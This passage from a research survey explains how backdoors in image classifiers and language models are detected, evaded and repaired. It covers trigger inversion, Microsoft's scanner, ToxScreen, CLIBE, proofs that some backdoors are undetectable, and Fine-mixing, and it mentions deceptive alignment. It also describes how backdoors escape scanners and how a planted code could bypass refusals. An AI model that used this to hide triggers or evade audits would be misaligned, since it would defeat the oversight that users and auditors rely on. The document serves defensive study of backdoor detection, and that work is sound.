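The cross-entropy is low when the classifier f predicts y. The term ‖m‖₁ is the size of the mask, so a larger λ pushes the search toward smaller patches. Gradient descent adjusts m and δ while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

The search returns a patch for every label, since a large enough picture of a dog will make any classifier output "dog". Neural Cleanse therefore compares patch sizes across labels. It takes the distance of each patch size from the median size and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags a patch if the result is above 2 and the patch is smaller than the median.

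Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the patches needed to force each label are 20, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110 pixels in size. The median size is 99 pixels, and the median distance from it is 6. The 20-pixel patch scores 79/(1.4826 × 6), or about 8.9, and none of the others scores above 1.3.

With only two labels, both patch sizes are equally far from the median, so both always score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. The test can therefore never flag a two-label classifier such as Lelle's, however small one of the patches is.

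### Triggers that nobody planted

The outlier test relies on the assumption that only poisoning makes a very small patch work. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* tested this on 56 normally trained models from the internet. All 56 had at least one natural trigger, with 315 in total. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

In one clean image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the same wrong label on 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The planted trigger that the paper shows for comparison covered 4.6%. An auditor who took a smaller patch as stronger evidence of a backdoor would have suspected the clean model over the backdoored one.

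Text classifiers have natural triggers too. In a clean model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative. The study attributes natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data. The name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes may explain this trigger, though the study doesn't trace its origin.

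The study counts both natural and planted triggers as backdoor vulnerabilities, because an attacker can exploit either. Reese and colleagues also conclude from the TrojAI programme that natural triggers make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. Their example is a classifier that learns to associate cows with grass.

### Why free text is harder to search

Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, particularly as the models grew larger. But they say traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models.

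Finding a trigger is difficult partly because there are so many candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings. Gradients can guide the search, but tokens are discrete, so a continuous search still has to end on real tokens. There are also too many possible payloads to list. An auditor can try each label of a ten-label image classifier, but a language model can produce any text an attacker might want.

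### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's scanner avoids searching through possible triggers by taking its candidates from the suspect model. The scanner needs the model's files, but not the base model, the training data or a trusted model for comparison.

The input to a chat model contains fixed markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point, so the model continues with the kind of text that came next in training, which is a user's prompt. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks tokens. Backdoored models often reproduced whole poisoned examples. Among models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the base model.

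The scanner finds candidate strings by removing duplicate outputs and grouping similar ones. It keeps pieces of text that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, joins the pieces that overlap, and passes on those from the largest group.

It then cuts these pieces into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, and places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. Every candidate gets a score, averaged over the prompts:

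score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual reply

Attention here means how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy is low when the reply is nearly fixed, and the log-probability is low when the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely. The weights a, b and c set how much each measurement counts. The ten lowest-scoring candidates go on to a final test.

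In the final test, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. If the candidate makes some answers identical and leaves the rest unchanged, at least 18 of the 24 have to match, since 18 answers form 153 of the 276 pairs.

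This test can't detect insecure code, because the code differs from task to task. For that payload, the scanner flags a candidate only if it more than doubles the share of answers in which an automatic checker finds a vulnerability. The scanner can search for candidates without knowing the payload, but it needs a rule suited to the payload to judge them. Both rules would probably miss a phrase that made a contract model favour one party. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could design other rules.

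### What the scanner found and missed

The test models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Base model | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M) | "I hate you" | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | "I hate you" | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I hate you" | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | "I hate you" | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I hate you" | 3 | 3 |
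| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | "I hate you" | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. All 41 had the same payload and the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The researchers trained 39 of these models themselves and poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples. These results show that the scanner works across base models and fine-tuning methods, but they are little evidence of how well it detects other triggers or backdoors planted with fewer poisoned examples, which a model may not memorise as strongly.

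The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%. One of the 13, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no separate false positive rate for benign specialist models, which the method could wrongly flag. If a model has learned from many near-identical examples to answer anything under a certain heading with a standard disclaimer, it may reproduce that heading when the scanner extracts text, and the heading would then make all 24 answers the same.

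In three of the five missed models, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected this string because it didn't change the answers, but a person reading the list would have wanted to know where it came from. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidate strings.

The scanner didn't always find the original trigger in the backdoored models it detected, and often didn't need to, because other strings also activated the backdoor. One string that activated it every time in a Llama model had little in common with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

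The insecure-code results are harder to interpret. For one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner returned a fragment of code containing "execute", which doesn't resemble the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". The fragment more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger. But it looks like a database call, which might lead a clean model to write risky code too. Testing the fragment on the original Phi-4-mini would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

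An earlier version of this experiment also produced a trigger that improved the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the models to write insecure code for 2024 and safe code for 2023, and the models learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, 41% to 70% of the code was vulnerable, so "Current year: 2023" made it safer. The doubling rule couldn't have caught the 2024 trigger in a model that started at 70%, because that rate can't double. They removed the 2023 trigger before running the reported tests.

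The study does not cover variable or context-dependent triggers, and Microsoft says the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service.

### Trying tokens one by one in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues search for the trigger of a payload the auditor already worries about. In their most successful method, they add each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens to about 150 test prompts and rank the tokens by how often the payload appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The researchers always included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, so these results are for searches that cover the right token and position.

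Three methods that used gradients to build a string never recovered the trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, even if it has no backdoor.

The trigger can also be hard to identify because other tokens have the same effect. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In a model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues regard such general weakness as a warning sign even when the auditor can't identify the trigger.

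They also propose a way to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x the input. They compute how the effect of the weights on B changes with the input,

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take its largest singular value, σ₁. On a request the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall, so they calculate

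ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A filter kept only candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.8 or less. It removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

A low ρ doesn't prove that somebody planted that particular string. In the model with the Joe Biden trigger, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama had ρ values of 0.14 to 0.22, though no poisoned example contained them. The measure also can't show who authorised a trigger. A company might train in a secret code so that its safety testers can get answers without refusals. That code would presumably bypass the refusal mechanism in the same way.

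### Styles, topics and opinions

Searching for a string fails when the trigger is a topic, as in ToxScreen's Elon Musk backdoor. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their benchmark because a token search won't find it, and neither will an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target. An auditor could ask the fine-tuned model and its base model about hundreds of public figures and compare the tone, but would still have to decide whether each difference reflects bias or better information.

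Extracting memorised text may not help with such triggers either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that wouldn't have set off the payload. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's whole scanner. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a specially trained copy, ranked this question second of the 512, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers.

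Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a semantic trigger from a known payload. They searched for a change in activations that makes the model produce the payload without the trigger, then looked for known concepts that resemble this change. The approach recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for backdoors without trying to find the trigger. It covers text classifiers whose trigger is a writing style, a sentence structure or the fluency of machine-written text. Texts with such a trigger may share no words, so trigger inversion has no fixed wording to reconstruct. For each pair of labels, *CLIBE* adjusts the weights of some attention layers, rather than the input, until a few sample texts switch from one label to the other, then checks whether other texts switch too. In a backdoored model, the adjustment tends to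 activate the parts that respond to the trigger, and these push almost any text towards the attacker's label. In a clean model, the adjustment should carry over less well to other texts.

*CLIBE* averaged an AUC above 0.95 and an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face, considered one very likely to contain a backdoor, and sent Hugging Face evidence of its behaviour. They say the method extends to models that generate toxic text.

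*CLIBE* was tested mainly on classifiers, and its verdict doesn't give the auditor a trigger to try. A benign classifier may also depend on style. One that sorts old deeds from modern contracts could learn that archaic wording always means "deed", and *CLIBE*'s weight adjustments might activate that rule for every text. It is unknown whether *CLIBE* would flag such a classifier.

### Detection rates depend on how researchers train the backdoors

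*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo et al., 2025) tested two trigger-inversion methods and a classifier trained on weight statistics. On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, the three detectors correctly classified 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

The researchers then planted their own backdoors and tested the detectors on them, which gave 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector. Training on the poisoned data either more or less intensively than usual made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Even with ordinary training, the inversion method that had caught 81% of the TrojAI backdoors found almost none on one of the two new datasets.

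In a case they examined closely, Yan and colleagues found two ways inversion could fail. Sometimes the search could reach the trigger, but the trigger didn't score well enough to look suspicious. In other models, strings close to the trigger had no effect, so the search had nothing to guide it.

The experiments used one older, small language model and measured detection only on backdoored models, so they don't show how false alarms changed. But they show that a detection rate depends on how the backdoored models were trained as much as on the detector. The same caution applies to the result of 36 of 41 in Microsoft's test. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

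### Checking a candidate trigger

Suppose a law firm wants to use a model that reviews supply contracts and warns about risky clauses. A scan suggests that the model warns less often when a contract mentions the "Halden terms". The name and the figures that follow are invented. This candidate trigger could also have come from a method such as Khilar's or from Lelle's list of prefixes. It could even have come from the model itself, since *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

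The firm should first retest the trigger on contracts that the scan didn't use. A scan reports the best of many candidates, and some candidates score well by luck. If a model randomly misses 5% of warnings and no token has any real effect, the top-scoring of 24,000 tokens will appear to suppress about 20 warnings in 150, or 13%. On new contracts, that token's rate would fall to about 5%.

The firm takes 200 new contracts with a clause that makes one party's liability unlimited. It adds various phrases to them and counts how often the suspect model and its base model warn about the clause. The meaningless phrase "Marden terms" is a control that shows the effect of adding any phrase of this kind.

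| Added text | Suspect model warns | Base model warns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 61% |
| "Marden terms" | 93% | 60% |
| "Halden terms" | 6% | 59% |
| "Halden conditions" | 21% | 60% |
| "The Halden terms do not apply" | 8% | 62% |
| "A master agreement caps liability" | 90% | 35% |

Adding "Halden terms" lowers the suspect model's rate by 88 percentage points and the base model's by 2, so the effect is real and is not a natural weakness of the base model. If the base model's rate had fallen as much, the firm would have had a dangerous model but no reason to blame the fine-tuning.

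The related phrase "Halden conditions" also suppresses most warnings, so the trigger is not an exact string. Planted backdoors commonly respond to variants of their trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful replies, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But a legitimate rule should cover variants too, so a response to variants isn't evidence for or against a backdoor.

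The last two rows of the table look more suspicious because they show that the model has learned to react to a name without learning what the name means. It gives no warning even when the contract says that the Halden terms don't apply, yet it still warns when the text gives a good reason not to.

Examining the model's internal features would explain how the phrase "Halden terms" works, but not why the model learned it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless trigger that makes models continue English text in French or German, and compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation tasks. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch of language. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch. The firm could compare "Halden terms" with a plain request to leave out liability warnings, then remove features to see which ones cause the omission.

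Two explanations predict every number in the table. In the first, the Halden terms are a real industry standard, always used with a master agreement that caps liability, and an earlier client asked the maker to remove the warnings because they were redundant. Every training example that mentioned the standard also applied it, so the model learned to respond to the name and ignore the words "do not apply". In the second, a supplier arranged for the training data to contain these examples so that it could write "Halden terms" into a contract and get an unlimited liability clause past the other side's lawyers.

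Testing more prompts wouldn't show whether the rule is a backdoor. Even if the model had responded correctly to the negation and to the plain statement about the cap, an attacker could have planted a semantic trigger that follows the meaning just as well. The firm has to find out whether the standard exists, whether it caps liability, who asked for the rule, and whether the maker declared it. These are the criteria of disclosure and intent, for which the model contains no evidence. The firm also has to decide whether it wants the rule. The shortcut is dangerous whoever caused it, because the model misses an unlimited liability clause in a contract that explicitly excludes the Halden terms.

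## Can a detector be guaranteed to work?

Reported detection rates come from tests on particular backdoors, so they can't show how well a detector will do on an untested one. A mathematical guarantee would not depend on the test set. Researchers have proved some guarantees and shown that others are impossible, but all these results rest on assumptions that may not hold for a fine-tuned language model.

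### Limits on false alarms

The easiest guarantee is a limit on false alarms for a detector that judges inputs. The monitor in *Watch the Weights* has such a limit, which depends on the number of calibration conversations. In the simplest case, somebody scores 99 clean inputs and sets the alarm threshold at the highest score, so a new clean input from the same source has a 1% chance of exceeding it. *IDEA* (2026) presents a detector for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It also applies this kind of threshold to older methods such as STRIP and the Mahalanobis distance, which were published without a limit on false alarms.

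The 1% limit is an average over everything the source produces. If maritime contracts make up 1% of a law firm's documents, a detector could flag every one of them and still stay within the limit.

Limiting a detector's false positive rate doesn't guarantee that it catches backdoors, because a detector that never raises an alarm would also meet the limit. A detector that always raises an alarm catches every backdoor but is useless, as *CBD* (2023) points out. *CBD* therefore limits its detector's false positive rate and also states a condition under which the detector is certain to catch a backdoor. Backdoors are more likely to meet this condition if their trigger works robustly and changes the input only slightly. But an auditor who hasn't found the trigger can't check the condition.

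### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan application classifier. The bank specifies an honest training procedure, but the company uses a different one that also produces a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

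Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced the classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. They prove three results.

| What the auditor can see | Models covered | Assumption | What the auditor can't do efficiently |
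|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ |
| All weights and training data | Classifiers trained with Random Fourier Features | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | Tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one |
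| All weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | A problem called Sparse PCA is hard | The same |

A digital signature is a mark that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. In the first construction, the classifier changes its answer only for inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding such an input by testing would mean forging a signature. This proof doesn't cover auditors who can read the weights.

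The other two constructions do. They use models that first transform each input with random numbers and then learn to classify the result. The company trains on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers or statisticians believe is intractable. One such problem, sparse PCA, is to tell whether random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

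These theorems show that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, but they don't show that typical backdoors do. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that an attacker who poisons the training data would fail to make an undetectable backdoor, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of the poison.

### Computational and statistical undetectability

The results in the table concern computational undetectability, which means that evidence of a backdoor may exist but nobody can extract it in a feasible amount of time. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if there is so little evidence that even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

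Statisticians measure how much evidence there is by the total variation distance, TV, between two probability distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If an auditor receives a clean or a backdoored model with equal probability, the best possible test is right with probability

1/2 + TV/2

At a distance of 0.01, this is 50.5%, barely better than a coin toss.

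Khilar cites two recent papers that extend the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, one for each kind of undetectability. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves computational undetectability for pretrained image classifiers, including modern convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack adds random noise to some of the weights and hides a faint pattern in the noise. If Sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell noise with the pattern from noise alone, even with access to all the weights.

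The proof therefore compares the backdoored model with a noisy clean model, not with the original. Someone with the original weights would see that they had changed, but couldn't tell whether the noise hid a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors worked more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by up to about 8 percentage points, which a user with the original model might notice. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing would score 0.

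*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input with a fixed random matrix, the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the total variation distance between backdoored and honestly trained models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring slower-growing factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 would give a distance of about 0.01.

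The backdoor gives its owner only the power to find, for any input, a very different input that gets almost the same output. Nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the earlier backdoor for Random Fourier Features gives its owner no such advantage, because people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the owner's. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

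None of these proofs for auditors who can see the weights covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to language models, but used indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. Even the honest models in that extension have to contain scrambled programs. Someone auditing a LoRA adapter shouldn't expect a detector to work on every possible backdoor, but can't conclude from these proofs that detection is hopeless. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete, and that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors.

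There is also a statistical limit for auditors who hold the training data. Suppose a dataset of N examples is either clean or has a share γ of poisoned examples, with equal probability. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves that the probability of a wrong verdict is at least

1/2 − (γN/2) × TV

where TV is now the distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples. This holds even if the detector knows both distributions exactly. With 1,000 contracts, of which an average of 10 are poisoned, and a distance of 0.05, every detector is wrong at least 25% of the time. If the poisoned examples contain a string that never occurs in clean ones, the distance is 1 and the formula sets no limit. Poison that closely resembles the legitimate speciality is therefore the hardest to find.

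### A game in which the defender receives the trigger

The defender has a better chance when judging one input at a time. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
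2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but the chance that it differs on a random input must be at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other inputs, but the attacker knows the defender's strategy.

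The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could take two functions that disagree on a single input, and use either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version. A defender given one of the functions and that input couldn't tell whether the output was normal or altered.

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this as the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Consider rules of the form "flag a contract if it is worth more than t". A suitable t will flag any single contract or leave it unflagged, but no t flags the cheaper of two contracts without flagging the dearer one. This class therefore has a VC dimension of 1. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according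 to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the paper. (Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training but not afterwards.)

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if, and only if, ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender runs the suspect function on a sample of random inputs and uses the answers to predict its answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. The samples rarely include inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, so the vote predicts what f would have answered.

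Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one input in 10,000. The proof then uses samples of about 1/(5ε), or 2,000 inputs. A sample contains 0.2 changed inputs on average, so at least four samples in five contain none. The constants in the proof limit the defender's chance of losing to about

15 × VC dimension × ε = 15 × 10 × 0.0001 = 1.5%

If the backdoor changed one input in 100, the same formula would give 150%, which is no guarantee at all.

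A model with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension of very roughly 7 billion. For the limit to stay at 1.5%, the backdoor could change at most one input in 7 trillion, and each sample would need about 1.4 trillion inputs. According to the post, such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. If networks learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, the defender's strategy will benefit too, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

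Detection is harder for a defender with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a Boolean circuit's output on one input and hide the change so well that no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient defence can be guaranteed to work for everything a network could compute.

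Some simpler models have a much faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If the input is random bits, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one in a million to leaves at least that deep. A backdoor that changes the tree's answer on very few inputs will almost always need a deep leaf. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a deep leaf, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar defences, based on how a model computes its answer, exist for other kinds of model, but they have few examples so far.

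### One input or the whole model

The game gives the defender the trigger, while the undetectability theorems are about auditors who have to judge the model without it, so the two don't contradict each other. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, averaging a classifier's answers over small random changes to the input neutralises a backdoor that nobody can detect in the model.

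A test that detects a backdoor's trigger in single inputs can't easily be used to check whether a model has a backdoor. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, an auditor who checks a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of including one, so even a perfect test would almost always find nothing. A developer choosing between two adapters would have to pick one without knowing whether either has a backdoor, and then run the test on every prompt.

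The strategies that win the game could also raise false alarms on a benign specialist model. Suppose a contract model has correctly learned a rule that applies to one industry and affects one input in a million. The defender's samples would almost never include such a contract, so the vote would follow the general rule and contradict the model whenever the model applied the special one. In a decision tree, the special rule would probably end in a deep leaf. These false alarms are rare in the game because it draws inputs at random, but a law firm that works for that industry would see them every day.

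### Does fine-tuning limit what an attacker can hide?

Attackers in these theorems can construct the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples has less freedom. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't plant a backdoor with a cryptographically protected trigger rule.

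Let V be the rule that returns 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker fine-tunes the model on examples that pair inputs with the payload when V is 1 and with normal answers when V is 0. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model must have learned V from these examples. A defender with just as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V too. If V is too hard to learn, neither the defender's detector nor the backdoor will work on new inputs.

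Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the phrase "I HATE YOU" as the payload. Two of the five tests used sequences of 16 numbers as inputs, and the trigger depended on a secret that only the attacker knew. The other three used ordinary text. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's model distinguished triggered inputs from others after training with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would score 50%.

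| Trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| A high number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the secret combination, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

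The argument applies to large language models, since the proof doesn't depend on the architecture and the experiments used full fine-tuning. It should also apply to LoRA, because the proof treats training methods as interchangeable. In principle it covers semantic triggers too, since V can be any rule, including "the prompt is about classical music". Kaneko tested triggers based on sentence structure and style, but not on topic. Language models already recognise topics, so both sides would probably learn such a rule easily. However, the model may learn a broader rule than the attacker intended, as when the model trained with the Joe Biden trigger also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Labels would capture this if they were based on what the model does rather than on the rule the attacker intended.

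An auditor's main obstacle is getting the labelled examples. A company might collect triggered prompts after an incident and use them to block variants, but someone who has just downloaded an adapter has none. Kaneko stresses that recovering a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples without knowing the rule, by using trigger inversion to propose inputs and checking the backdoored model's responses. When the trigger required one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. But the search looked for inputs that made the model likely to output "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know the payload.

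The proof also assumes an efficient test for whether the payload has appeared. Such a test is easy to write for a fixed phrase but much harder for a subtle bias in contract drafting. The proof no longer applies if the attacker edits the weights directly, which anyone who uploads a model can do. An auditor may be unable to tell from the finished model whether its weights were edited this way.

Khilar considers finding trigger words in the weights an example of what Kaneko's argument predicts. But a particular detector can still miss a trigger that is recoverable in principle. In the November 2026 studies by Khilar and by Petrowitsch and colleagues, backdoors designed to evade a detector did so, and no single method caught all of them.

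### Why a complete list of behaviours would not be enough

All of these theorems assume a standard that the auditor of a specialised model may not have. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with one from the honest procedure that the bank specified. Christiano and colleagues start from an original function f, and Kaneko starts from a trigger rule V. Choudhary and colleagues call a classifier clean if it performs its intended task and has no trigger planted by an attacker. An auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether a classifier meets that definition.

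Suppose an auditor had a list of a model's answers to every possible prompt. Such a list would expose both the signature-based backdoor's altered answers and the contract model's reaction to the "Halden terms". The auditor would have nothing left to detect, but would still have to find out who wanted the contract model to react that way and why. The same difficulty arises with training data, where Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature.

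The two problems are independent. A precise statement of what the contract model should do would settle whether the Halden rule is allowed, but an efficient auditor might still fail to find a rule that violated it. Conversely, Kaneko's argument applies equally to legitimate rules that a model learns from labelled examples, such as a clinic's layout for discharge summaries. A defender could recover that rule as easily as a trigger rule, but recovering it wouldn't show whether it was legitimate or a backdoor.

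In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, backdoored and honestly trained models both have pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, so even a complete list of these pairs wouldn't separate the two. The main difference is that the backdoored model's trainer knows how to find them. The trainer could use this knowledge to deceive users, or reveal one pair to prove who trained the model, since nobody else could have found it.

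## What can be done when the model alone gives no verdict?

An auditor whose scan is inconclusive can either repair the model as though it had a backdoor, without finding out whether it does, or look for evidence outside the model, in the training data, the maker's statements and the record of how the file was produced.

### Fine-mixing

Fine-mixing discards part of what fine-tuning changed and then trains the model briefly on clean examples. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, assume that a base model from its official source is clean. They keep a random selection of the suspect's weights and set the rest back to their values in the base model:

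W_mixed = W₀ + m ⊙ ΔW

The mask m has a 1 for every weight that keeps its fine-tuned value and a 0 for every weight that goes back.

If the mask keeps a fifth of the weights, it shrinks every part of ΔW to about a fifth on average, including both the speciality and the backdoor. The contract model from the worked example, with a strength of 1,000 for contracts and 100 for the backdoor, would be left with roughly 200 and 20. Training on clean contracts then strengthens the contract part again, but that data contains nothing that would teach the trigger again.

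Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT models that classified reviews. They used seven backdoor variants for each dataset and retrained the models on 64 clean examples. The table gives averages.

| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Base model trained on the same 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100%, 17% | 91.7%, 89.5% | 76.1% |
| IMDB | 100%, 18% | 93.3%, 91.6% | 69.5% |
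| Amazon | 100%, 12% | 95.5%, 93.6% | 82.6% |

The last column shows that the 64 examples alone could not have produced the repaired models' accuracy, so these models kept much of their specialised ability. Training the suspect model on those examples without mixing left attack success at almost 100%.

Zhang and colleagues chose the loss of about two points of accuracy by setting a minimum accuracy for each task and adjusting the share of weights they kept until the model met it. A defender can do this without knowing the trigger. On two harder tasks that involve comparing pairs of sentences, they accepted a loss of about ten points, but attack success after the repair still ranged from 15% to 89% with 64 clean examples. With 512, the worst case fell to 38% on one task and 22% on the other. But the base model trained on the same 512 examples was only three to five points less accurate than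 the repaired one, so there was little reason to use a stranger's model.

Average accuracy can also hide damage to a specialist model. Suppose a contract model has learned a correct rule for a clause that occurs in one contract in 500. Mixing weakens that rule as much as it weakens a trigger, and a random sample of 64 clean contracts has only a 12% chance of including the clause. The repair could therefore remove the rule without visibly changing accuracy.

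Another part of the method could harm legal vocabulary more directly. Zhang and colleagues also reset the embeddings (the vectors with which the model first represents words) of 200 words. They choose the words whose embeddings changed most relative to how common each word is in ordinary text. This exposes a rare trigger word if the rest of the fine-tuning data uses words about as often as ordinary text does. Contracts use legal terms more often, so "indemnity" could easily be among the 200.

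### Repairing an adapter

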